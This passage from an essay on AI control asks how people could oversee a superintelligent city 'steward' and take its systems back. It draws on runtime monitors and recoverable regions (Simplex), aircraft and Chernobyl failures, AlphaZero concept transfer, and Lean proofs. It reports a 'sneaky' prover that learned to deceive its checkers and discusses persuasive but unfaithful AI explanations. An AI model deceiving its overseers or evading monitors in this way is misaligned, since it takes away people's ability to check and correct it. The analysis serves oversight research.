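Gunter Stein worked at Honeywell, which supplied the X-29's control hardware and software, and he discussed the aircraft in a 1989 lecture called *Respect the Unstable*. In the printed version, Stein (2003) gives the worst growth rate of the instability as 6 per second, at which an error doubles about every 0.12 seconds. He compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, which falls faster than a long one and too fast for most people to react. His rule of thumb is that a control system should respond at least ten times as fast as the instability grows. By that rule the X-29 needed a response rate of 60 per second. Its hardware managed about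 40, and Stein estimates that people manage 10 to 15.

The instability depended on how the aircraft was flying. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft*, the NASA engineer Jared Grauer lists growth rates for several flight conditions, including about 1.5 at low speed near the ground and 5.1 at nine tenths of the speed of sound. In Stein's comparison, the slower rate corresponds to a stick about 14 feet long. A person might be able to balance that, but a pilot would have to do the equivalent while landing the aircraft.

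Christian Gelzer, chief historian at the NASA centre that tested the X-29, told CNN that engineers expected the aircraft to break up before the pilot could eject if all three flight computers failed together. Each of these digital computers therefore had an analog backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on. If a second failed, the system switched to the analog computers, and it could keep working if one of those failed too. NASA considered the risk of total failure equivalent to the risk of mechanical failure in a conventional system.

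The backups were analog because the X-29's three identical computers ran the same program, so one error in it could stop them all. The backups also used simpler rules, responding in pitch only to how fast the nose was rising or falling. The X-29 therefore fell back on a simpler set of computers, and the pilot was never expected to take over from them.

The engineers understood the X-29 well but not perfectly. Design teams argued for years before they agreed that the instability, not poor work, was keeping them from meeting the military's usual safety margins. The aircraft flew only because it got an exemption. Grauer later found that Stein had misidentified the cause of one important limit. But even a pilot who understood the aircraft perfectly would have needed to react several times faster than a person can. The X-29 was legible enough to its engineers, but a pilot could not operate it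 unaided. This was not skill loss, because more training would not have helped.

### Too far out to recover

Spare computers protect an aircraft only against some failures. Sweden's Gripen fighter was also unstable, though its errors grew about half as fast. It too had three digital computers with three analog backups. A prototype crashed on landing in 1989, apparently with all its control hardware working. Stein attributes the accident to limits on how fast the control surfaces could move. Engineers redesigned the control rules, but another Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993.

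Any controller has limited strength, so it can stabilise an unstable system only from states that are close enough to the target. A small example shows why. Suppose that a quantity x should stay near zero but drifts away from it in proportion to its size, and that a controller can apply a correction u:

dx/dt = x + u

A controller that can push with a strength of up to 5 in either direction can hold x at 3 indefinitely by setting u = −3. If a controller with a maximum strength of 1 takes over at x = 3, then even at full strength x keeps growing, at first at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2 and then faster. The weaker controller can bring x back to zero only if x starts in its recoverable region, the range between −1 and 1, where its full push is stronger than the drift.

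| Starting value of x | Time to reach zero with a push of 5 | Time to reach zero with a push of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 seconds | 0.69 seconds |
| 0.9 | 0.20 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| 0.99 | 0.22 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| 3 | 0.92 seconds | never |

Someone who takes over at x = 3 with the weaker controller will fail even if they know the equation, the exact state and the best possible action.

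A delay in the takeover shrinks the region further. If the weak controller starts one second after the strong one stops, x grows by a factor of 2.7 during the delay, so it has to be below 0.37 when the strong one stops. With a delay of three seconds, it has to be below 0.05. A malfunction is worse than a stop, because if the strong controller starts pushing the wrong way at full strength, the weak one has to take over within 0.18 seconds, even if x was zero when the malfunction began.

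### Using a controller that nobody can verify

In the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called Simplex, in which a complex controller runs the system while a simple, proven one stands by. Engineers had originally used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment.

Sha's later paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with a program that sorts lists. In its example, engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast one, because a small checking program makes sure that it only rearranges the list and that the result is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

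A controller's output is harder to check, because nobody may be able to say whether a particular command to an aircraft is the right one. Simplex checks where the command would take the system:

1. Engineers write down limits that the system must never cross, such as a maximum engine speed.
2. They build a simple controller that gives up performance for stability.
3. They work out the states from which the simple controller can bring the system back to its target without crossing a limit on the way. This is the recoverable region.
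4. The complex controller runs the system, and a monitor keeps checking the state.
5. If the system is about to leave the region, the monitor gives control to the simple controller.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller well before the system reaches a limit. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, Foo compares switching at the limit to stopping a car just before it hits a wall.

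For the third step, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that works like height in a bowl. The number is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls whenever the simple controller is in charge. A system that starts below a certain height can therefore never climb above it. In the example, x² is such a function. When the weaker controller pushes against x as hard as it can, x² changes at the rate

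2|x| × (|x| − 1)

This is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1, except at zero. With more variables, the region is typically an ellipsoid, and software looks for the largest one that fits inside the limits. The true region is usually larger, so the monitor will sometimes switch unnecessarily.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses rules Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 is supposed to stay within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle. Sha counts the 747's rules as simple because long use has left few surprises in them, even though they would not look simple to an outsider. A city could likewise count the control rules from its old grid as simple.

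### Why the backup should be simple

Residents who worried about relying on one steward might prefer three that vote. In his article, Sha argues against splitting a fixed budget that way. In his model, as Foo presents it, a program's chance of completing a mission without failing is e^(−C/E), where C is the program's complexity and E is the effort spent on it. Suppose a complex program has a 90% chance when it gets the whole budget.

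| Use of the budget | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 90% |
| Three complex programs that vote, each with a third of the effort | 82% |
| Three complex programs with a perfect monitor | 98% |
| One complex program, a backup a tenth as complex, and a perfect monitor | 99.6% |

Voting does worse than a single program because each of the three programs gets less effort and has only a 73% chance of working. The simple backup does best, even though it gets only half the effort, because less can go wrong in it. These figures are based on the assumptions that the programs fail independently and, in the last two rows, that the monitor never makes a mistake. Both assumptions are generous, as Sha acknowledged. Stewards trained in similar ways could easily make the same mistake, which would make voting even less useful.

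### Neural networks with a simple controller behind them

Simplex suits neural networks, which often perform well but are hard to verify. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested it on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. A small neural network controlled the motor, with a standard controller as the backup. The monitor computed an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds, where 0 meant perfect balance and 1 was the edge of the estimated region. It switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and let the neural network resume only when the index dropped below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards a fall, and the backup kept it from falling.

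They also isolated the neural network from the equipment by running it on a separate part of the computer. Only the safe part could read the sensors or drive the motor. It sent measurements to the network and received suggestions back. The monitor could also switch to the backup controller if the network's answer came late.

Even for a pendulum, they could only estimate the region. They tested points along its edge in simulation, varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and the backup never failed, though they note that this is no guarantee. In principle, the monitor should also predict the next state, in case one bad command moves the pendulum out of the region before the next check. They left this out to save computing time, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

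Their second test used a small rover driving down a corridor with obstacles. Nobody could write equations for everything it might meet, so the researchers set limits on things like its speed and its distance from obstacles. They report that the backup handled the neural network's unsafe behaviour in both tests.

Other researchers are trying to make the design less restrictive. The complex controller can operate only in states that the backup can handle, and engineers' estimates of those states are usually cautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) switches among several backups so that the complex controller can use more states. The system, whose main controller had learned by imitating examples, stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. *Towards Safe Path Tracking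 Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes a similar pairing for controllers that learn by trial and error. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes using Simplex switching to supervise machines that include large general-purpose AI models.

These results are encouraging for small machines. In all of them the backup is automatic, and the pendulum's monitor runs its checks every two thousandths of a second. People could not take over that quickly, so a city's fallback would often have to rely on conventional automation, as the recovery of the Iberian grid did.

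### Limiting where a steward may take the city

A steward's mandate could borrow from Simplex by limiting the conditions in which the steward may run a system, as well as requiring it to explain itself. The steward could then run the grid by methods that nobody understands, provided that the fallback could take over from any state it put the grid in. This complexity limit applies to operating conditions, whereas a charge for connections limits a system's structure. A legibility requirement alone would not be enough, because at x = 3 nobody could save the system, however well the steward explained it.

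For the grid, the rule might require enough spare capacity to be running at all times for conventional controls to keep the power on if the steward stopped without warning. Inspectors could test this by disconnecting the steward from one district, without needing to understand how it chose its settings.

Under this rule, the city loses whatever it could have gained outside the region. According to Foo, Sha expected the simple controller to have the larger region in most cases, so that it would not restrict the complex one. That is plausible when both controllers move the same control surfaces and engineers have designed the simple one for stability above all, but much less so when the complex controller is a superintelligence and the fallback is a few dozen people with ordinary software. The steward is then like the controller that can push with a strength of 5. It could safely hold x at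 3, but the rule would keep x close to zero.

Airliner designers have accepted some loss of efficiency to keep their aircraft stable. Designers at Boeing told Stein that they were unlikely to build unstable airliners unless the aircraft were supersonic, even though instability can save weight and drag. Stein also describes the Airbus A320, which pilots steer entirely through computers in normal flight. Because it is stable, it can keep cruising if the computers fail, and the crew can bring it down with a basic mechanical system. A complete failure just before touchdown could still be catastrophic. The X-29, an unstable research aircraft, gave its pilots excellent control at steep angles to the airflow, but NASA reports that it did not show the overall reduction in drag that earlier studies had suggested. One research aircraft can't settle how much a steward could gain from unstable designs,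 but it suggests that some of the expected gains may not appear.

The city could also give up less by improving the fallback. In the example, a backup that could push with a strength of 4 would make x = 3 recoverable, if it took over fast enough. A steward that wanted more freedom would therefore have a reason to build better fallbacks, which is a useful incentive to put in a mandate.

A planned handback needs less protection than a sudden failure. A willing steward at x = 3 could push x down to 0.3 in less than a second and then hand over. The mandate might therefore let the steward leave the region as long as it could return within an agreed time. This rule would be less restrictive, but it relies on the steward to return. It would fail if the steward broke down, or if voters dismissed the steward because they no longer trusted it to operate the controls. The city might also have come to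 depend on x being 3, and returning to 0.3 would then be safe but very unpopular.

### No one can draw the region for an economy

The pendulum's state has four variables and its equations are in textbooks, whereas an economy has millions of variables and nobody knows its equations. Testing every combination of 20 values for each of four variables takes 160,000 simulations. Forty variables, still far fewer than an economy has, would take about 10⁵².

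Engineers have ways of dealing with uncertainty about which system they have. Topcu and Packard (2009) discuss a method in which a single Lyapunov function covers a whole family of possible systems, but engineers still have to know the family. In an economy, people also react to the rules. If a city announced that it would take over the banks once deposits had fallen by a fifth, depositors would start withdrawing their money well before then.

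When there is no precise model, as with many chemical processes, Foo notes that engineers may have to find the region by experiment. The same district tests could do this for some services, but the city could not safely find out how bad a food shortage people can recover from. It would need cruder limits for that, like the rover's minimum distance from obstacles. It might require three months of food in storage, or enough cash in circulation for people to buy groceries while electronic payments were down. Nobody could prove that such limits were sufficient, but they would still be useful because they would rule out some of the worst states and officials could check them by counting.

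Sha thought the idea of recovery applied to politics too. One of his examples was democracy, where being able to remove bad leaders is better than relying on finding infallible ones. But like the vote on the steward's mandate, this works only if the next leader can recover the country from the condition the last one left it in.

### Keeping the backup and the limit in working order

A fallback can become useless without anyone touching it. Suppose the steward redesigns the system so that x drifts twice as fast:

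dx/dt = 2x + u

The weaker controller can still push with a strength of 1, but it can now recover only if x is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the monitor still uses the old region, it will allow x = 0.8 and switch too late. After every significant redesign, the city would have to recalculate the region and test the fallback on the current system. The 777's designers had to do this once for a new aircraft, but the city would have to do it constantly if the steward changed the grid every week. The mandate might therefore also have to limit how often the steward could redesign the system.

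A correct proof can also miss problems that appear when the code runs. UCSD PL's *Model meets reality* (2015) describes how researchers at the University of California, San Diego spent months proving that a software monitor would never let a small drone leave a box-shaped space. They were proud of the result until they ran the code, and they concluded that controlling a physical machine takes more than proving theorems.

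Someone also has to enforce the limit. The nuclear reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was stable at full power but unstable at low power, so its regulations prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. During a test, the power dropped to 30 megawatts. The operators brought it back to 200 megawatts by pulling out control rods until only six to eight were left in the reactor, below the minimum of 30 rods. They had also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When the power began to climb, the remaining controls inserted rods at full speed, but this was too slow to stop it.

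Stein blames the designers as well as the operators, because the designers relied on written rules when they could have built equipment to enforce them. He thinks an automatic shutdown could have saved the reactor even quite late in the test. His account is simplified and dates from 1989, and later investigators put more weight on a flaw in the control rods, which briefly strengthened the reaction as they went in. That flaw makes his point about recovery stronger, because the emergency control was dangerous in the state the reactor was in by then.

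The city would need to build its limits into equipment that the steward could not switch off, and the residents would need their own meters and monitor. Otherwise, the only evidence that the grid was still in its recoverable region would come from the steward.

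## Chess concepts, machine proofs and explanations people can check

With their own meters, the residents could see when the steward was taking the grid out of its recoverable region, but the head of electricity would still not know why the grid works or how to change it. A willing steward could try to teach her. The closest test of this so far is a chess experiment in which some of the world's best players studied concepts from a program that could beat them all.

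### Finding ideas that people lack

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether it had learned ideas that people lack, and whether people could learn them. They published the results in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

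When AlphaZero considers a position, its neural network turns the board into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a particular weighting of those numbers, so that the weighted sum is higher when the concept is present. They took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position and compared it with lines it had rejected. Then they looked for the simplest weighting that gave the preferred line at least as high a score after every move:

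v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here v is the weighting, z⁺(t) is the set of numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the corresponding set for a rejected line. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

Many of the resulting concepts could have been useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first checked whether another AI could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only the concepts that patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for better than patterns in human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Of every 1,000 concepts, 17 or 18 passed both filters.

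One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently wasteful detour works because the pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced.

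### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, including current and former world champions. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They tried to solve the puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

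| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Each change is a whole number, so eight rises, three ties and two falls with a total gain of 11 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still larger than chance would usually produce, though by a much narrower margin than the reported error implies.

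It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, because no comparison group of grandmasters spent the same time studying ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. The four might have picked up a general tip, such as that AlphaZero often plays quiet moves and surprising sacrifices, rather than the specific concepts. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players of this standard, who are always looking for unusual ideas. They did run the comparison on their AI pupil, which learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept. That makes it more plausible that the grandmasters learned the concepts, but a neural network is a poor substitute for a human comparison group.

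The filtering matters more for a handback, because the head of electricity would have to learn whichever concepts the grid depends on, including any that are hard to teach. Because the researchers kept only concepts that one AI could teach another, the result doesn't show whether people could learn the rest. Some of the discarded concepts may have been easy for people, or may have applied to only one position, so 97.6% is not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn.

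Learning only half of an AI's ideas would be a bigger problem for an engineer taking back a grid than for a chess grandmaster. Grandmasters played well before AlphaZero existed and can still do so without its ideas, but an engineer who understands only half the ideas behind a grid might not be able to run it at all.

However, the lessons were short and the pupils could not ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting people try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would respond, which should show them why their plans fail. A steward that spent ten years preparing for a handover could give every engineer in the city this kind of practice.

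A chess program's most useful ideas may be the hardest to teach people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of its network, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced answers.

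### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Perhaps the residents could do without some of this understanding if they could check the steward's work. Mathematicians have taken this idea furthest. They can write a proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. People have to trust the kernel, but they don't have to trust or even understand the author of the proof.

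If the steward agreed to simplify the grid before leaving, the residents could ask it to prove formally that the simpler grid meets their requirements, instead of taking its word for it.

Formal verification can also save a lot of reading. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that to learn what Lean's kernel has verified, a person can read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of argument. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but said that its AI had generated the arguments and that it hoped mathematicians would put them in context.

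### Seven hundred papers at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, which left mathematicians with far more results to put in context. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

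Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The count of 719 excludes three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the day after release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated a central argument in one of them and that the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others to repair proofs and correct claims.

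Many mathematicians found the papers hard to use. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

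Opinions of the work itself were more mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI rubbish. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he saw were better at citing other people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era.

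These are early reactions from a few experts, and mathematicians often need months or years to accept a major result. Still, the reactions suggest how slowly people would absorb a steward's work. If one specialist needed two weeks to assess each of the 372 groups, the whole release would take that person about fifteen working years. Hundreds of specialists could share the work, but many would have to stop their own research. Meanwhile, OpenAI has continued to announce results. On 26 October, it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. It has not published the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

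### What the kernel leaves unchecked

Even when the kernel accepts a proof, somebody has to check that the formal statement means what people intend. Suppose the city wants proof that its spare capacity, supply minus demand, never drops below zero. If the statement uses whole numbers starting from zero, which include no negatives, Lean defines 3 minus 5 as 0. The theorem is then true of every possible grid, including one where demand exceeds supply. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and an engineer who read only the English summary would have no reason to suspect a problem, though someone who knew Lean might spot it quickly.

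A formal proof can also differ from its accompanying written explanation. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Its answer is that solutions can break down, and it published the proof both as a paper and in Lean. But a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two versions and found that they don't match. In one example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), an estimate in OpenAI's paper is stronger than the one the corresponding Lean code proves. The Lean version therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is right.

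Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, so the result may well be true. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If they did, mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the result holds are studying an argument the kernel has never checked.

A steward's manual could have the same fault even if the steward didn't mean to deceive anyone. The steward might prove that the grid design in its computers is safe, while the manual describes a slightly different one. Engineers would then learn the wrong design from a manual that seemed to be backed by a proof.

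### Changing a design that the kernel has approved

People who can verify a design may be unable to adapt it. For example, anyone can check by multiplication that 8,051 is 83 × 97. But if the requirement changes slightly and they need the factors of 8,057, which are 7 and 1,151, the old answer doesn't help. Factoring is an extreme case, since for most machines a small change in requirements doesn't call for a completely new design.

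In the city, the steward might prove that the grid can lose any one power station without a blackout. Five years after the steward leaves, the council closes a station by the river. The theorem no longer applies, because it was about a grid that included that station. An engineer who understood the proof would know whether it depended on that station or whether others could take its place in the argument, while one who knew only that the kernel had accepted the proof would have to start again.

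Lean could help her a little, because she could enter the change, rerun the kernel and see which step fails. Naur's group B had to rely on group A for such warnings. But the failed step doesn't show her what to do instead, particularly if she never knew what the step was for. A proof also doesn't show which worn-out component on the real grid is causing a fault.

Another of OpenAI's results had a better outcome. In May 2026, its model solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. According to noze, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it. Will Sawin later showed that δ could be 0.014. So people could take an AI's proof, explain it and make its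 result more precise. This was one proof, though, and OpenAI gave the experts time to read it before announcing the result.

Formal checking may be most useful for repairs if people get help from weaker AIs. When the station by the river closes, the city could ask several of them to propose a new arrangement with a proof, and discard any proposal whose proof the kernel rejects. The residents could do this without trusting the AIs or following their reasoning, but they would have to state exactly what they want from the grid, without leaving out anything important. At least one of the AIs would also have to be capable of finding an answer, and there might not be one that could if the original design needed a superintelligence.

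### What it costs to be easy to check

A steward could also write solutions that people can check by reading them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured how making solutions easier to check affects accuracy. They trained language models on grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became accurate, but its solutions no longer looked like human ones, and people with limited time had trouble judging them.

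The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a smaller one, the verifier, which estimated whether a solution was correct. The prover was asked to play either a helpful role, in which it scored highest by convincing the verifier of correct solutions, or a sneaky role, in which it scored highest by convincing the verifier of wrong ones. In each round, they first trained the verifier on a mix of solutions from earlier rounds, so it gradually became harder to fool.

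Training made the helpful prover more accurate, but it remained less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers call this gap a legibility tax. It shrank in later rounds but did not disappear. Human judges also became better at recognising that the helpful prover's solutions were correct, although training had involved only the small verifier.

They also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, because its mistakes had grown subtler. A city that rewarded its steward for convincing explanations, without an independent way to check whether they were true, might therefore end up rewarding better deception. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this because their problems had known answers. There is no complete set of known answers for a power grid, although engineers can test many claims about one.

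This is the most direct evidence so far that making solutions legible reduces performance, and on these problems the loss was tolerable. But it covers only short solutions to school problems, and a test of today's models would need much harder problems to show any difference. Kirchner and colleagues also define legibility more narrowly than taking back a system requires, because their judges only had to decide whether a solution was right, not adapt it to a new problem.

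OpenAI reported that its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to put it into Lean and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Making the result checkable by machine added about a fifth to the time. That is a small addition for a famous problem, but it left mathematicians with a paper that doesn't match the code.

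Engineers can also try to build explanations into the way a model works. One method forces a model to base its predictions on concepts that people understand, which an expert usually chooses in advance. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a version that instead draws the concepts from what the model has already learned, to try to improve both accuracy and clarity. Andreas Hotho of the University of Würzburg, who was not involved, told MIT News that this could make explanations more faithful to the model. The researchers still need to stop unwanted concepts from leaking through, because a model could otherwise rely on something that its explanation leaves out.

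A mandate could use the same idea by requiring the steward to control the grid only through quantities engineers already use, such as voltage and spare capacity. This would limit the complicated messages that could defeat a cap on the number of connections, but the steward would lose any benefit of using its own concepts.

### Asking AI to explain what it designs

AI is beginning to take part in designing AI. In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West called for systems that do this to produce explanations and tools that people can follow. According to the summary in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026), they argue that time is running out to keep AI intelligible, and that people could come to depend on systems they neither understand nor govern effectively.

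The timing they propose is sensible, because a designer can explain a choice most easily when making it, whereas people who ask ten years later may have to guess. The proposal also gives the work of explaining to the AI, which has the most time for it. An AI that can redesign a grid overnight could presumably also write several manuals that night, for readers with different training, and build simulators for them to practise on.

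The weak point is the requirement that people can follow the explanations, because they can follow false ones too. An explanation is faithful only if it describes what actually produces the result. The bird program's reasons were easy to follow but unfaithful, and the sneaky prover's false solutions became more persuasive. Even a well-intentioned steward would have to simplify, and it could leave out an interaction that seemed too complicated to explain but later caused a blackout.

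The behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues that an explanation doesn't have to reveal a system's inner workings. In his view, people have always coordinated without seeing inside each other's heads because they can reach a shared understanding by interacting. This is a good account of how people work with a colleague, and it may be enough while the steward is in charge. After a handback, the engineers could no longer interact with the steward, so they would need to have learned enough from it beforehand to carry on by themselves.

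For that purpose, an accurate account of the grid from the steward matters more than a faithful account of its own reasoning. Thompson's algorithm had no reasons for its design, yet he and Layzell could explain most of the circuit it produced. Engineers can also test an account of the grid more easily, because they can inspect the grid itself.

The examiners could run the comparison that the chess experiment lacked. Half the engineers would study the steward's explanation, while the other half would spend the same time measuring the grid themselves. Both groups would then predict the effects of unfamiliar changes, such as disconnecting a line or adding a factory. If those who had read the explanation were more confident but no more accurate, the explanation would be persuasive without being useful. The examiners could also plant false explanations to see whether anyone noticed. Most of the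 law students who certified the Catala code had missed a planted error.

The engineers could not test every claim in the steward's manual. Suppose it makes 1,000 claims about the grid and ten are wrong. If the engineers test 100 at random, they have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, they have to test about 260. If they find one that is wrong, they have to decide how far to trust the 740 they have not tested.
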